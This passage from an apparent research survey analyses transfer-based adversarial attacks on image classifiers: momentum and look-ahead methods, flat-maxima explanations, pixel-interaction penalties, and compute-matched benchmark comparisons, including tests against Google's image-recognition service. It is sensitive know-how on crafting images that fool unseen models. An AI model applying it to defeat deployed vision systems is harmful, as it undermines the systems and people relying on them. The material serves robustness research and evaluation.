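The loss curves in *The Power of Decaying Steps* suggest a different problem. Tao and colleagues tracked the loss on the surrogate and on a victim, and described I-FGSM and MI-FGSM as overfitting. If an attack overfits, increasing the surrogate's loss faster won't fix that. Smaller late steps might help by limiting how far the image adapts to the surrogate, but decaying schedules did little for I-FGSM, the attack with the clearest decline. The dual example helped it much more with the same amount of computation, without measuring the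 surrogate's gradient at the image being built. For I-FGSM, at least, where the attack takes its gradients seems to matter more than how quickly its steps shrink.

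## Why steadier directions and flat maxima may transfer better

Any explanation of why one update rule transfers better than another must link some property of the surrogate to the behaviour of a different model.

### Attacking as a kind of training

Training adjusts a network's weights to do well on the training data, in the hope that the network will also do well on new data. Similarly, an attack adjusts an image's pixels to fool the surrogate, in the hope that the image will also fool the victim. Dong and colleagues used training terms to explain I-FGSM's poor transfer, writing that FGSM's single large step "underfits" the surrogate while many greedy steps "overfit" it. Niu and colleagues extend the analogy by treating the surrogate as the training data and the victim as the test data.

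If the analogy holds, whatever helps a network generalize should help an image transfer. More training data helps networks generalize, and Dong and colleagues found that I-FGSM transfers far better from three surrogates than from one. Randomly altering the training images also helps networks generalize, and randomly resizing or shifting the image helps attacks transfer. Stopping early limits overfitting, and I-FGSM transfers better after a few iterations than after many.

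The analogy has produced good ideas, but it breaks down in at least two places. With a single surrogate, the training set contains only one example, the surrogate itself, while the attack adjusts hundreds of thousands of pixel values. One surrogate is not enough to determine which of its weaknesses other models share.

The surrogate and victim also come from different distributions, whereas generalization theory usually assumes that training and test data come from the same one. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a ResNet-50 surrogate and a vision transformer victim. Both learned from the same images, but their architectures and training strategies differ, so a guarantee that assumes a shared distribution could be misleading.

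Training averages the loss over many examples, which cancels out the peculiarities of each. An attack with one surrogate has no other models to average over, so it often averages over nearby images instead. This helps only if changing the image a little resembles changing the model. The argument for flat maxima depends on the same assumption.

### Two peaks and a shifted victim

Suppose an image has one adjustable value, and the surrogate's loss has two peaks that are far apart. The loss is 10*e*<sup>−(*x*/0.1)²</sup> around the sharp peak and 6*e*<sup>−*x*²</sup> around the broad one, where *x* is the distance from the top of each peak. Maximizing only the surrogate's loss favors the sharp peak, where the loss reaches 10.

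Now suppose the victim's loss is the same curve moved sideways by 0.2. The finished image stays where it is, so it is now 0.2 away from the top of the victim's peak:

$$10\,e^{-(0.2/0.1)^2} = 10\,e^{-4} \approx 0.18, \qquad 6\,e^{-0.2^2} = 6\,e^{-0.04} \approx 5.8$$

The image on the sharp peak has lost almost all its effect, while the one on the broad peak has lost 4%. Other shifts give different results:

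| Shift | Victim's loss at the old sharp maximum | Victim's loss at the old broad maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.05 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

The sharp peak is still the better choice if the shift between the two models is below about 0.07. Flatness helps when the shift is larger, but not so large that the image leaves the broad peak too.

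For victims of this kind, flatness comes with a guarantee. If the victim's loss is *V*(*x*) = *J*(*x* + *s*) for some shift *s* of at most *r* in every pixel, then

$$V(x) \ge \min_{\|u\|_\infty \le r} J(x+u)$$

RAP tries to maximize the right-hand side, which is the loss under the worst shift. If the shift is equally likely to be anything up to *r*, the victim's average loss is the smoothed loss that neighbourhood averaging tries to maximize.

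#### A victim that flatness does not help

The loss surfaces of two real networks are unlikely to differ only by a sideways shift. More generally, *V*(*x*) = *J*(*x*) + *D*(*x*), where *D* is the difference between the two models' losses at the same image. Suppose *D* is zero around the sharp peak and −5*e*<sup>−*x*²</sup> around the broad one. The victim's loss is then 10 at the top of the sharp peak and 1 at the top of the broad one, so an attack that chose the flat maximum would do much worse.

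Making the broad peak even broader wouldn't help, since the victim could have an equally broad dip in *D*. This might happen if the surrogate relied heavily on some texture that the victim mostly ignored. Flatness limits how much a fixed model's loss changes when the image changes, but a transfer attack applies the same image to a different model.

### The bound behind DRAP

Zheng and colleagues developed DRAP, the version of RAP for several surrogates, from an inequality that treats flatness and the difference between models separately. They work with risk, which is the expected loss of the attacker, so a low risk means a successful attack. Write *R*<sub>V</sub> for the average risk over all the victims the attacker might face and *R*<sub>K</sub> for the average over the *K* surrogates in hand. With probability at least 1 − *q* over the choice of surrogates,

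$$R_V(x') \le R_K(x') + \Big[\max_{\|u\|_2 \le \rho} R_K(x'+u) - R_K(x')\Big] + \frac{1}{c_1} D + c_2 r + C_K$$

| Term | What it measures | Can the attacker measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| *R*<sub>K</sub>(*x*′) | how badly the attack does on its own surrogates | yes |
| the bracket | sharpness, or how much worse it does at the worst neighbour within *ρ* | approximately, by searching for that neighbour |
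| *D*/*c*<sub>1</sub> | discrepancy between victims and surrogates | no, because it depends on the victims |
| *c*<sub>2</sub>*r* | a constant tied to *r*, the highest surrogate risk among the images used to define *D* | in principle, from the surrogates |
| *C*<sub>K</sub> | a penalty for having only *K* surrogates | yes, but it is infinite for one surrogate |

In its simplest version, which assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, the discrepancy is the largest difference between an image's average risk on the victims and its average risk on the surrogates, taken over all permitted images whose surrogate risk is at most *r*. With *c*<sub>1</sub> = 1, the constant term disappears and the inequality is partly obvious, because the gap for this image can be no larger than the largest gap for any such image. Other versions allow a larger *c*<sub>1</sub>, which shrinks the discrepancy term but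 increases the constant.

Flatness plays a narrower role in this bound than the paper's emphasis might suggest. The sharpness term comes from the step that generalizes from the *K* surrogates to the distribution they came from. *D* alone accounts for the difference between that distribution and the victims. Suppose the surrogate risk is 0.05, the sharpness 0.10 and the discrepancy 0.30. Leaving *C*<sub>K</sub> aside, the bound is 0.45, and a perfectly flat maximum would lower it only to 0.35. The example with the missing broad peak has the same limitation.

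The derivation assumes that the attacker draws the surrogates independently from a distribution of models. In practice, attackers pick a few well-known networks, often just one. The penalty for having few surrogates is

$$C_K = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{d}{2}\log\Big(1 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{\rho^2}\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{\log K}{d}}\Big)^2\Big) + \log\frac{K}{q} + \tilde O(1)}{2(K-1)}}$$

where *d* is the number of pixel values. With one surrogate the denominator is zero, so the theorem has nothing to say about the standard test in this field. With ten surrogates, a 299 by 299 image and *ε* and *ρ* both equal to 16, *C*<sub>K</sub> is about 72, which is useless when risk can't exceed 1. Getting it down to 1 would take about 47,000 surrogates.

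*ρ* is a straight-line distance, so a value of 16 changes each pixel by only about 0.03 on average. A larger *ρ* makes *C*<sub>K</sub> smaller but also widens the neighbourhood in the sharpness term. Once that neighbourhood reaches the clean image, the attack fails completely on the worst neighbour, and the bound is again uninformative.

The inequality is therefore best read as a design guide. It suggests using varied surrogates and looking for an image that still fools all of them after small changes. Zheng and colleagues report that both parts contributed to DRAP's success, but their evidence is experimental and doesn't depend on the theorem.

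### Interactions between perturbed pixels

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) give a different explanation in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They argue that a perturbation transfers badly when its effect depends on many pixels acting in combination. Such a combination may exploit a detail of the surrogate, and if another network responds differently to a few of the pixels, the changes to the rest lose their effect.

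To measure this, they treat the pixels as players in a cooperative game. Let *v*(*S*) be the margin of error when only the pixels in the set *S* carry their perturbation, meaning the highest logit of any wrong class minus the logit of the true class. With two pixels, *a* and *b*, the interaction is

$$I_{ab} = v(\{a,b\}) - v(\{a\}) - v(\{b\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

If each pixel alone raises the margin by 1 and the two together raise it by 5, the interaction is 3. With more pixels, the effect of any pair depends on which others carry their perturbation, so the definition uses Shapley values, which average over all those possibilities. Computing this for every pair is impossible for an image of realistic size, but the average over all pairs of *n* pixels simplifies to

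$$\mathbb{E}[I_{ij}] = \frac{1}{n-1}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[v(\Omega) - v(\Omega\setminus\{i\}) - v(\{i\}) + v(\varnothing)\big]$$

where Ω is the set of all pixels. The bracket compares what pixel *i* adds when every other pixel already carries its perturbation with what it adds alone.

Interaction between pixels is related to flatness but distinct from it. For a small perturbation δ, the interaction between pixels *a* and *b* is roughly δ<sub>a</sub>*H*<sub>ab</sub>δ<sub>b</sub>, where *H* is the Hessian of the margin. Interactions depend on the entries of the Hessian that link different pixels, whereas smoothing over independent pixel noise penalizes the diagonal entries. An attack could in principle reduce either kind of entry without changing the other.

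#### What the propositions cover

Wang, Ren and colleagues' first proposition compares one large step with *m* small ones:

$$\delta_{single} = \alpha m\,\nabla J(x), \qquad \delta_{multi} = \alpha \sum_{t=0}^{m-1} \nabla J(x + \delta_t)$$

Here δ<sub>t</sub> is the perturbation after *t* steps. The average interaction in the multi-step perturbation is at least as large as in the single-step one. Since multi-step attacks also tend to transfer worse, the researchers inferred that interactions and transferability are negatively related.

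The proposition concerns plain gradient steps, without the sign function or a perturbation limit. The two perturbations are only roughly the same size, and that difference alone can produce the result. For example, suppose the loss is *a* + *b* + *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the changes to two pixels, with α = 0.1 and two steps. The single-step attack moves each pixel by 0.2, which gives an interaction of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. In the multi-step attack, the gradient has grown to 1.1 by the second step, so each pixel moves by 0.21 and the interaction is 0.044. The two perturbations point in the same direction, and with sign steps and a common ε they would be identical.

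To analyse momentum, Wang, Ren and colleagues replaced MI-FGSM's running sum with the plain average of all gradients so far, again without normalisation or signs. They prove that this version's average interaction is no larger than that of the ordinary multi-step attack, although they write more cautiously that momentum reduces interactions "in most cases".

The weight each attack gives to successive gradients may explain this. Over ten steps, the ordinary attack counts each gradient once, while the revised momentum attack counts the first gradient 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.9 times and the last only 0.1 times. Its perturbation therefore stays closer to the single-step one, which has fewer interactions. MI-FGSM also gives early gradients more influence, so the argument probably applies to it to some extent. But having few interactions can't fully explain transfer, since MI-FGSM transfers much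 better than single-step FGSM in Dong and colleagues' tests on normally trained victims.

#### Penalizing interactions directly

Wang, Ren and colleagues ran the supporting experiments on ResNet and DenseNet models. They made perturbations with many settings, stopped every attack at the same perturbation length, and found that settings with larger average interactions produced perturbations that transferred worse.

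They also tested the idea by subtracting the average interaction from the surrogate's loss during the attack. To keep the computation manageable, they divided the image into a 16 by 16 grid and measured interactions between cells instead of pixels. The results below are averaged over seven normally trained victim models, with ε = 16/255 and 100 steps.

| Attack | ResNet-34 surrogate | DenseNet-121 surrogate |
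|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multi-step attack | 43.7% | 52.8% |
| With momentum | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| With the interaction penalty | 68.8% | 74.0% |
| Averaging gradients over Gaussian noise | 70.2% | 82.6% |

The penalty added 21 to 25 points, far more than momentum did. The ordinary attack's tendency to get worse with more steps is unlikely to explain the difference, because they chose the best of the 100 steps for every attack by leave-one-out validation. Images optimized only to minimize the interactions, with no classification loss, still transferred better than random noise.

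Yet averaging gradients over noise did at least as well without measuring interactions. Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that such averaging also tends to reduce interactions, which fits their explanation and others equally well. Their penalty needs gradients at partly perturbed images, where some cells have reverted to the clean image, so it also uses gradients from more points than the ordinary attack does.

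### Evidence that flat maxima transfer better

Ge and colleagues state the flatness hypothesis as an assumption about two adversarial versions of the same image. They assume that the version with the smaller maximum gradient norm in a small neighbourhood around it will, with high probability, tend to transfer better.

They tested it by adding a penalty on the gradient norm to existing attacks, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and seven other models as victims. The average success rate rose by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM, which they say "strongly validates" the assumption. The test is useful because it changes the attack instead of just observing a correlation. But the penalized version also takes gradients at a randomly chosen neighbour, and they report only success rates for the comparison. The test doesn't establish that, for a given clean image, the flatter of two adversarial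 images transfers better.

Qiu and colleagues, who devised NCS, measured flatness and transfer together. They made adversarial versions of 100 images with nine attacks and sampled 100 points around each. Their loss slope is the average change in the surrogate's loss between the image and a sampled point, divided by the distance. A lower slope means a flatter region. The gradient counts are the ones they report for their comparisons.

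| Attack | Gradients per image | Slope, ResNet-50 | Success, ResNet-50 | Slope, Inception v3 | Success, Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 0.440 | 58.3% | 0.299 | 48.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 0.400 | 62.8% | 0.233 | 60.5% |
| Pre-gradient momentum | 10 | 0.335 | 68.6% | 0.214 | 66.0% |
| VMI-FGSM | 200 | 0.349 | 79.3% | 0.229 | 71.5% |
| VNI-FGSM | 200 | 0.318 | 83.9% | 0.200 | 77.5% |
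| EMI-FGSM | 200 | 0.369 | 79.1% | 0.230 | 79.3% |
| RAP | 3,100 | 0.065 | 79.6% | 0.051 | 79.7% |
| PGN | 400 | 0.100 | 89.4% | 0.095 | 89.4% |
| NCS | 200 | 0.063 | 94.0% | 0.034 | 92.1% |

Spearman's rank correlation between slope and transfer was −0.90 for ResNet-50 and −0.87 for Inception v3, where −1 means that one ordering exactly reverses the other. Qiu and colleagues also correlated transfer with the standard deviation of the sampled losses and reported stronger correlations of −0.92 and −1. Recalculating these from their published values gives −0.88 and −0.95, so the standard deviation isn't clearly the better measure.

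Some attacks also don't fit the pattern that the ranks suggest. With ResNet-50, EMI-FGSM's slope was almost six times RAP's, yet the two attacks transferred equally well. VNI-FGSM's slope was about five times RAP's, yet it transferred better. The flattest attacks have nearly identical standard deviations (0.3937 for NCS, 0.3939 for RAP and 0.3940 for PGN), but their success rates range from 79.6% to 94.0%. With 100 points around each of 100 images, sampling error alone is probably larger than the differences in standard deviation.

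#### Flat but too low

A flat maximum does not help if its loss is low. In the two-peak example, cutting the broad peak's height from 6 to 0.15 would make the sharp peak the better choice even at a shift of 0.2. Niu and colleagues argue that attacks such as PGN have a milder form of this problem, because independent random neighbours give unstable gradients, and averaging those gradients leads to a region that is flat but lower than it could be. They say that momentum alone finds peaks that are high but narrow.

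They support this with plots of the average loss around 32 adversarial images. Their own attack, GGS, reached a flat region with a higher maximum than PGN's, and its images also had the highest loss on victim models.

In their targeted results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM produced the chosen class for 98.1% of images on the surrogate itself, but for fewer than 0.1% across the eight victims. PGN managed 49.5% on the surrogate and RAP only 26.4%, so both often failed even on the model whose gradients they used. GGS reached 90.7% on the surrogate and also transferred best, though its success rate on the victims was still low. A high surrogate loss was clearly not enough for transfer, but a low one also limited it.

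### Flatness or averaging?

Attacks that find flat maxima also tend to average many gradients. Averaging could improve transfer simply by removing noise from the direction of each step. It would also lead to flatter regions, because the attack climbs a smoothed loss. Flatness and transfer would then rise together even if flatness had no effect on transfer.

The table from Qiu and colleagues can't rule this out. The rank correlation between the number of gradients and transfer is about 0.8 on both surrogates, not much weaker than the correlation between flatness and transfer. But the relationship with flatness largely persists among attacks that use the same number of gradients. Flatter attacks transfer better without exception among the three with ten gradients on both surrogates, and among the four with 200 gradients on ResNet-50. On Inception v3, EMI-FGSM breaks the pattern because it has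 the steepest slope in its group but the second-best transfer. Seven attacks are too few to settle the matter, and they differ in much more than flatness.

Theory hasn't established the link between flat maxima and transferability either. Ge and colleagues assume the link and support it with experiments, and Qiu and colleagues list its "under explored" theoretical basis as a limitation of their work.

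A small change to PGN would provide a better test. PGN averages the gradient at each random neighbour with the gradient at a second point slightly downhill, which penalizes steep slopes. To a first approximation,

$$J(x + hv) \approx J(x) + h\,\|\nabla J(x)\|_2$$

where *v* is the uphill direction. Taking the second point uphill, with the same equal weights, would therefore *reward* steep slopes. A third version could take the second point the same distance away in a random direction. All three would use 400 gradients, the same sampling radius and the same ε. If flatness matters in itself, the downhill version should transfer best and the uphill version worst, at least among images with similar surrogate loss and perturbation size. If averaging does the work, the three should transfer about equally well.

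GGS resembles the uphill version more than the downhill one, because it places its neighbours in the direction that should raise the loss. Yet it transferred better than PGN with half as many gradients, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that PGN's advantage comes from its penalty on steep slopes. The comparison isn't a clean test, because GGS also uses a different sampling radius and moves its neighbours much further than PGN's short second step does, too far for the approximation above to be reliable. Its images also still ended up in flat regions, according to Niu and colleagues' plots.

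Another experiment would test Ge and colleagues' assumption in its original form, which compares two adversarial versions of one image. One could run a single attack on the same clean image many times with different random seeds, then measure the flatness, surrogate loss and victims' loss for each result. Every run would average the same number of gradients, so if the flatter results transferred better, that number couldn't explain why. Comparing only results with similar surrogate loss would also separate flatness from the strength of the attack.

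## Which gains remain at equal cost

Most comparisons of transfer attacks give every attack the same number of steps, usually ten. But an attack may compute one to 40 gradients per step, so a new update rule can beat MI-FGSM while using many more gradients. In the few studies that compared update rules at equal compute, or at least tuned the older attacks first, several of the published gains shrank or disappeared.

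### Gradients per image

The table lists how many gradient evaluations each attack's algorithm requires at its usual settings. The last column gives the average success rate over twelve victims (three convolutional networks, four transformers and five defences) in the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Calculation | Gradient evaluations | Average success |
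|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 28.7% |
| I-FGSM | 10 × 1 | 10 | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 10 × 1 | 10 | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 × 1 | 10 | 35.0% |
| MI-FGSM with global initialisation | 5 + 10 | 15 | 40.1% |
| IE-FGSM | 10 × 2 | 20 | 38.3% |
| GNP | 10 × 2 | 20 | 38.9% |
| EMI-FGSM | 10 × 11 | 110 | 50.9% |
| NCS | 10 × 20 | 200 | 75.7% (as MEF) |
| VMI-FGSM | 10 × (20 + 1) | 210 | 48.8% |
| GRA | 10 × (20 + 1) | 210 | 65.4% |
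| PGN | 10 × 20 × 2 | 400 | 68.2% |
| RAP | 100 + 300 × (10 + 1) | 3,400 | 49.8% |

The RAP count uses the settings of Qiu and colleagues, with 100 ordinary steps followed by 300 steps that each take ten inner gradients and one outer gradient. This adds up to 3,400 gradients. They report 3,100, which matches the sum without the 300 outer gradients.

The benchmark's paper states the number of steps but not the number of samples per step, which is set in its code, so its runs may not match these counts exactly. RAP's count is the least certain, because its usual 400 steps conflict with the benchmark's common setting of ten. MEF uses about 200 gradients if it samples as NCS did in 2024.

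Wang and colleagues' own averages are higher because they include the surrogate, which nearly every attack fools. Including it raises I-FGSM's average by six points, to 27.7%, but MEF's by less than two, to 77.5%. The gap between weak and strong attacks therefore looks smaller than it is on unseen models.

Attacks with more gradients generally transfer better, but the budget doesn't decide everything. VMI-FGSM, GRA and probably MEF all use about 200 gradients, yet their averages run from 48.8% to 75.7%. EMI-FGSM does slightly better than VMI-FGSM with about half as many. (OPS, which averages gradients over many random image transformations, scores higher than any of these, at 90.4%.)

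Wang and colleagues see the failure of several later attacks, including AI-FGTM and AdaMSI-FGM, to outperform VMI-FGSM as evidence of unfair comparisons in earlier papers. But VMI-FGSM uses about 210 gradients, while these two attacks use about 10. MI-FGSM is a fairer baseline, at 33.1%. AI-FGTM is below that too, at 31.0%, while AdaMSI-FGM is slightly above it, at 34.9%. The benchmark therefore gives good reason to doubt AI-FGTM, but not AdaMSI-FGM.

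### Momentum after tuning

I-FGSM and MI-FGSM use the same amount of compute when they run for the same number of steps. In the benchmark, momentum adds more than 11 points. However, ten steps suit MI-FGSM much better than I-FGSM, so a comparison at equal compute can still favour one attack.

Zhang and colleagues report success both at the default settings and at the best settings they found for each attack. VGG-16 was the surrogate.

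| Attack | Default | Tuned | Lead over I-FGSM, default | Lead over I-FGSM, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.1% | 51.6% | – | – |
| MI-FGSM | 55.6% | 56.7% | 19.5 | 5.1 |
| NI-FGSM | 57.4% | 58.6% | 21.3 | 7.0 |
| EMI-FGSM | 65.0% | 67.1% | 28.9 | 15.5 |
| VMI-FGSM | 69.5% | 73.8% | 33.4 | 22.2 |

Tuning raised I-FGSM by 15.5 points and MI-FGSM by only 1.1, which cut momentum's lead by almost three quarters. Since I-FGSM got steadily worse with more steps, its best setting must be close to a single step, which is FGSM. The remaining 5.1-point lead is close to MI-FGSM's 4.4-point lead over FGSM in the 2026 benchmark. So the large default lead mostly reflects how badly I-FGSM does after ten steps. Dong and colleagues found a much larger lead over FGSM in 2017, so a five-point lead may not hold for every set of models.

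Momentum therefore still helps at a matched budget, but its gain is much smaller when compared with an attacker who knows when to stop. The larger figure applies to an attacker who wants to run ten steps anyway, perhaps to make sure of fooling the surrogate.

For the tuned figures, Zhang and colleagues judged settings by their success on the victim models, which a real attacker couldn't do. The tuned attacks also use different numbers of gradients. VMI-FGSM was still improving at 20 steps, which take about 420 gradients, while I-FGSM did best with one or two steps.

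In a test on Google's image-recognition service, tuning existing attacks helped about as much as adding new techniques. Zhang and colleagues made 100 adversarial images with each of five attacks, using VGG-16 as the surrogate. Average success was 23.6% at the default settings. Tuning raised it by 11.6 percentage points, and adding all their new techniques raised it by another 10.8.

The gains from starting with momentum already built up shrink less after tuning. Global initialisation added 5.1 points to MI-FGSM at the default settings and 5.0 after tuning. Random global initialisation added 8.8 points at the default settings and 8.1 after tuning.

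### Look-ahead with ten gradients

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, compared 23 transfer attacks and gave attacks of the same kind the same settings. MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM and pre-gradient momentum, which looks ahead along the latest gradient only, each had ten steps and therefore ten gradients. The test used 5,000 images that all four of the study's convolutional networks classified correctly. These are the results with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, averaged over the other three convolutional networks and shown separately for the transformer ViT:

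| Attack | Convolutional, ε = 16/255 | Convolutional, ε = 8/255 | ViT, ε = 16/255 | ViT, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 73.2% | 55.5% | 31.4% | 17.3% |
| NI-FGSM | 76.8% | 57.0% | 31.1% | 17.6% |
| Pre-gradient momentum | 81.9% | 63.7% | 33.3% | 19.0% |

NI-FGSM gains at most four points over MI-FGSM, and almost nothing on ViT. Pre-gradient momentum gains eight or nine points on the convolutional networks and about two on ViT, with no extra computation.

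Larger perturbations don't explain why pre-gradient momentum transfers better than MI-FGSM. Zhao and colleagues compared the adversarial images with the originals using PSNR, a logarithmic measure of pixel differences on which higher values mean a closer match. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, pre-gradient momentum scored 26.0 and MI-FGSM 24.9, so pre-gradient momentum changed the images less. At 8/255, the two were about equal, at 31.9 and 32.1.

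Zhao and colleagues also varied how many past gradients the look-ahead includes, from one to 100, and found that success fell as the number rose. This supports using only the latest gradient, but summing more gradients also tends to lengthen the look-ahead, which could explain the drop instead.

*Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which presents the TA-Bench benchmark, found almost no difference between the three. It used ten models, each serving in turn as the surrogate against the other nine. The attacks ran for 100 steps of 1/255, with ε set to 8/255, on 5,000 images that every model classified correctly.

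Each victim model applied its usual preprocessing. A ResNet-50 victim, for example, resized the image to 256 by 256 pixels and cropped the central 224 by 224. An attacker wouldn't know these details, and many earlier tests had left these steps out. Including them raised the victims' average accuracy on I-FGSM images made on ResNet-50 from 86.2% to 87.8%, so tests without them slightly overstate attack success.

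Li and colleagues combined each kind of momentum with several random changes to the image, such as added noise, resizing and shifts. They computed one gradient per step for every combination, so each attack used 100 gradients. The best combinations left the victim models with an average accuracy of 42.42% with pre-gradient momentum, 42.45% with Nesterov look-ahead and 42.46% with plain momentum, where lower accuracy means a stronger attack. I-FGSM alone, also using 100 gradients, left them at 91.58%.

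A likely reason the look-ahead stopped mattering is that the image changes in TA-Bench already meant each gradient was computed away from the current image. The look-ahead does the same in a less varied way, so it may have had little left to add. Against this, Zhao and colleagues found that adding random resizing and padding left the ranking of attacks largely unchanged, but TA-Bench's best attacks used four kinds of change at once. The smaller perturbation limit can't be the reason, because Zhao and colleagues found a clear gain from the look-ahead at 8/255 too.

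The evidence therefore supports look-ahead along the latest gradient at equal compute for attacks that use the image as it is. The evidence for NI-FGSM's look-ahead is weaker, and neither kind of look-ahead seems to matter once an attack includes enough random changes to the image.

### Variance tuning against plain averaging

VMI-FGSM beats MI-FGSM but computes 21 times as many gradients, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the variance-tuning correction is useful. To test this, Li and colleagues compared variance tuning with a simpler attack that adds the same kind of random noise to the image, computes the same number of gradients per step and averages them. The simpler attack was stronger on average across the surrogates. They present the results in a graph without exact figures, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

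Li and colleagues' test may have somewhat understated how well variance tuning works. Variance tuning takes its correction from the previous image, which adds noise that momentum later cancels. If the test ran both attacks without momentum, that noise would have remained. But Niu and colleagues' experiment included momentum, and plain averaging still outperformed variance tuning by almost 16 points.

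TA-Bench doesn't report what variance tuning adds to its strongest combination of image changes and momentum. There is little reason to expect a large gain, because that combination already includes random noise, and plain noise averaging beat variance tuning in a direct comparison. Gains over a weak baseline can also be misleading. When Li and colleagues added NAA, which disrupts a network's internal features, to I-FGSM, the victims' accuracy fell from 91.58% to 72.65%. When they added it to the strongest combination, accuracy was 42.60%, slightly worse for the attacker than the 42.42% without it.

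Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on the interaction penalty, which is meant to keep an attack from relying on many pixels acting together. Computing the penalty requires gradients from images with parts of the perturbation removed. Removing random patches of the perturbation and averaging the same number of gradients, without the penalty, worked better. The penalty's large gains are therefore poor evidence that interactions between pixels determine transferability.

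Averaging over noisy copies isn't necessarily the best use of a large budget either. Zhao and colleagues compared it with random resizing and padding, using Inception v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the victim. Noise averaging with 20 copies per step succeeded 68.6% of the time, more than the 65.4% for resizing and padding with a single copy. When both methods used 20 copies, resizing and padding did better, at 76.5%.

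In the main results from Zhao and colleagues, noise averaging with five copies and 50 steps took 250 gradients and averaged 85.0% at 16/255 and 63.5% at 8/255 on the three convolutional victims. Pre-gradient momentum reached 81.9% and 63.7% with ten gradients. Noise averaging therefore used 25 times as many gradients to gain about three points at the larger limit and nothing at the smaller one. They tested each technique separately, so the noise averaging had no momentum and would probably have done better with it.

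Averaging gradients from nearby points still clearly helps. MI-FGSM gains little from more steps, so extra gradient evaluations are better used at those points. But the variance-tuning correction isn't justified when methods are compared at the same number of gradient evaluations.

There is a better case for choosing the sampled points more cleverly. In Niu and colleagues' experiment, gradient-guided sampling (GGS) beat random directions by 16 points with the same amount of computation. This is one of the largest gains for any update rule at a matched compute budget, but the experiment used a single surrogate and was run by the team that designed the attack.

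How much EMI-FGSM gains from sampling along a line is untested at equal cost and distance.

### Flatness at a matched budget

The flatness-seeking attacks include the strongest update rules in the 2026 benchmark and the one that requires the most computation. NCS beats PGN with half as many gradients, so extra computation can't explain its lead. It is unclear whether its flatness term contributes to that lead, because the published weight on the spread of losses is practically zero.

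Ge and colleagues' experiment with almost no penalty is close to a matched test, because PGN still used 400 gradients and lost about six points. However, the two gradients in each pair then came from nearly the same place, so the attack effectively sampled 20 places per step instead of 40. That loss of variety could explain some or all of the six-point drop. MI-FGSM averaged over 40 separate noisy copies would be a better control.

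In the 2026 benchmark, GNP and IE-FGSM have equal budgets, as both compute one gradient at the current image and one a little further uphill. GNP subtracts part of the uphill gradient, which penalises steep slopes, while IE-FGSM averages the two gradients, which to a first approximation rewards steep slopes. GNP averages 38.9% and IE-FGSM 38.3%, and they differ by at most two points on every victim. If avoiding steep slopes were very useful in itself, GNP should have a clear lead. This evidence is only suggestive, because the attacks probably look different distances uphill, and IE-FGSM's distance may be too long for the approximation to hold.

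The evidence for a gain at equal compute is weakest for RAP. In the benchmark, RAP is one point ahead of VMI-FGSM and one behind EMI-FGSM. Zhang and colleagues also compared RAP with VMI-FGSM using eight surrogates together. VMI-FGSM did better against all five defences and fooled Google's service on 73 of 100 images, compared with 52 for RAP. At the settings in the table, RAP needs 16 times as many gradients as VMI-FGSM. Qin and colleagues showed that RAP improves the attacks it builds on, but those attacks used 400 gradients and RAP used thousands. Whether RAP would beat the same attacks with an equal number of averaged gradients is untested.

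### Step-size rules

Changing the step size usually adds no computation, so step-size rules are easy to compare fairly. The gains are mostly small. AdaMI's adaptive steps added about two points to MI-FGSM, and AdaMSI-FGM also beats MI-FGSM by about two points in the 2026 benchmark. I-FGS²M, which gives pixels with larger gradients larger steps, averages 25.7% in that benchmark, compared with 21.7% for I-FGSM, but still does worse than FGSM.

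Tuning reduces the benefit of scheduled steps. The logarithmic schedule's gain for VMI-FGSM fell from 4.4 points at the default settings to 0.3 after Zhang and colleagues tuned both versions. The exponential schedule's gain for MI-FGSM fell less, from 4.3 to 3.2 points. For I-FGSM, three of the four schedules did worse than tuned constant steps, and the fourth added only 0.6 points.

Enlarged steps may deserve more attention than shrinking ones. The patch-wise attack, which takes enlarged steps and spreads any excess over neighbouring pixels, averages 40.2% in the 2026 benchmark with ten gradients, seven points above MI-FGSM. Most of the lead comes from convolutional networks and defences, and on the transformers it is three points behind. It is unclear how much the larger steps and the spreading each contribute.

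### Smaller perturbations and targeted attacks

Equal gradient counts don't guarantee a meaningful test of transfer. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, argue that at the customary limit of 16/255, an untargeted attack may succeed just by damaging the image. Many classifiers would then make mistakes even if they had no particular weakness in common with the surrogate. They propose four controls:

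- **A smaller limit.** The main untargeted test uses ε = 4/255, which leaves less room for general damage.
- **A chosen target class.** At 16/255, general damage is unlikely to make a victim predict one particular wrong class.
- **Models with different robustness.** The surrogate and victim share an architecture, but only one of them has had training or other treatment to resist attacks. This helps separate the effects of architecture and robustness.
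- **Images that every model gets right.** No attack then gets credit for errors that the victim would have made anyway.

The last control matters in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. Against one adversarially trained network, MI-FGSM scored 22.6%, NI-FGSM 22.4% and pre-gradient momentum 22.8%. But that network misclassified 22.2% of the clean images, so none of the attacks achieved much and the differences between them are meaningless.

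Some update rules could also have an advantage because they do more general damage to the image. Judging by Zhao and colleagues' PSNR figures, MI-FGSM changed a typical image by about 45% more than their basic iterative attack did, although both had a limit of 16/255. Larger perturbations may explain some of momentum's gain over the iterative attack, though not its gain over FGSM.

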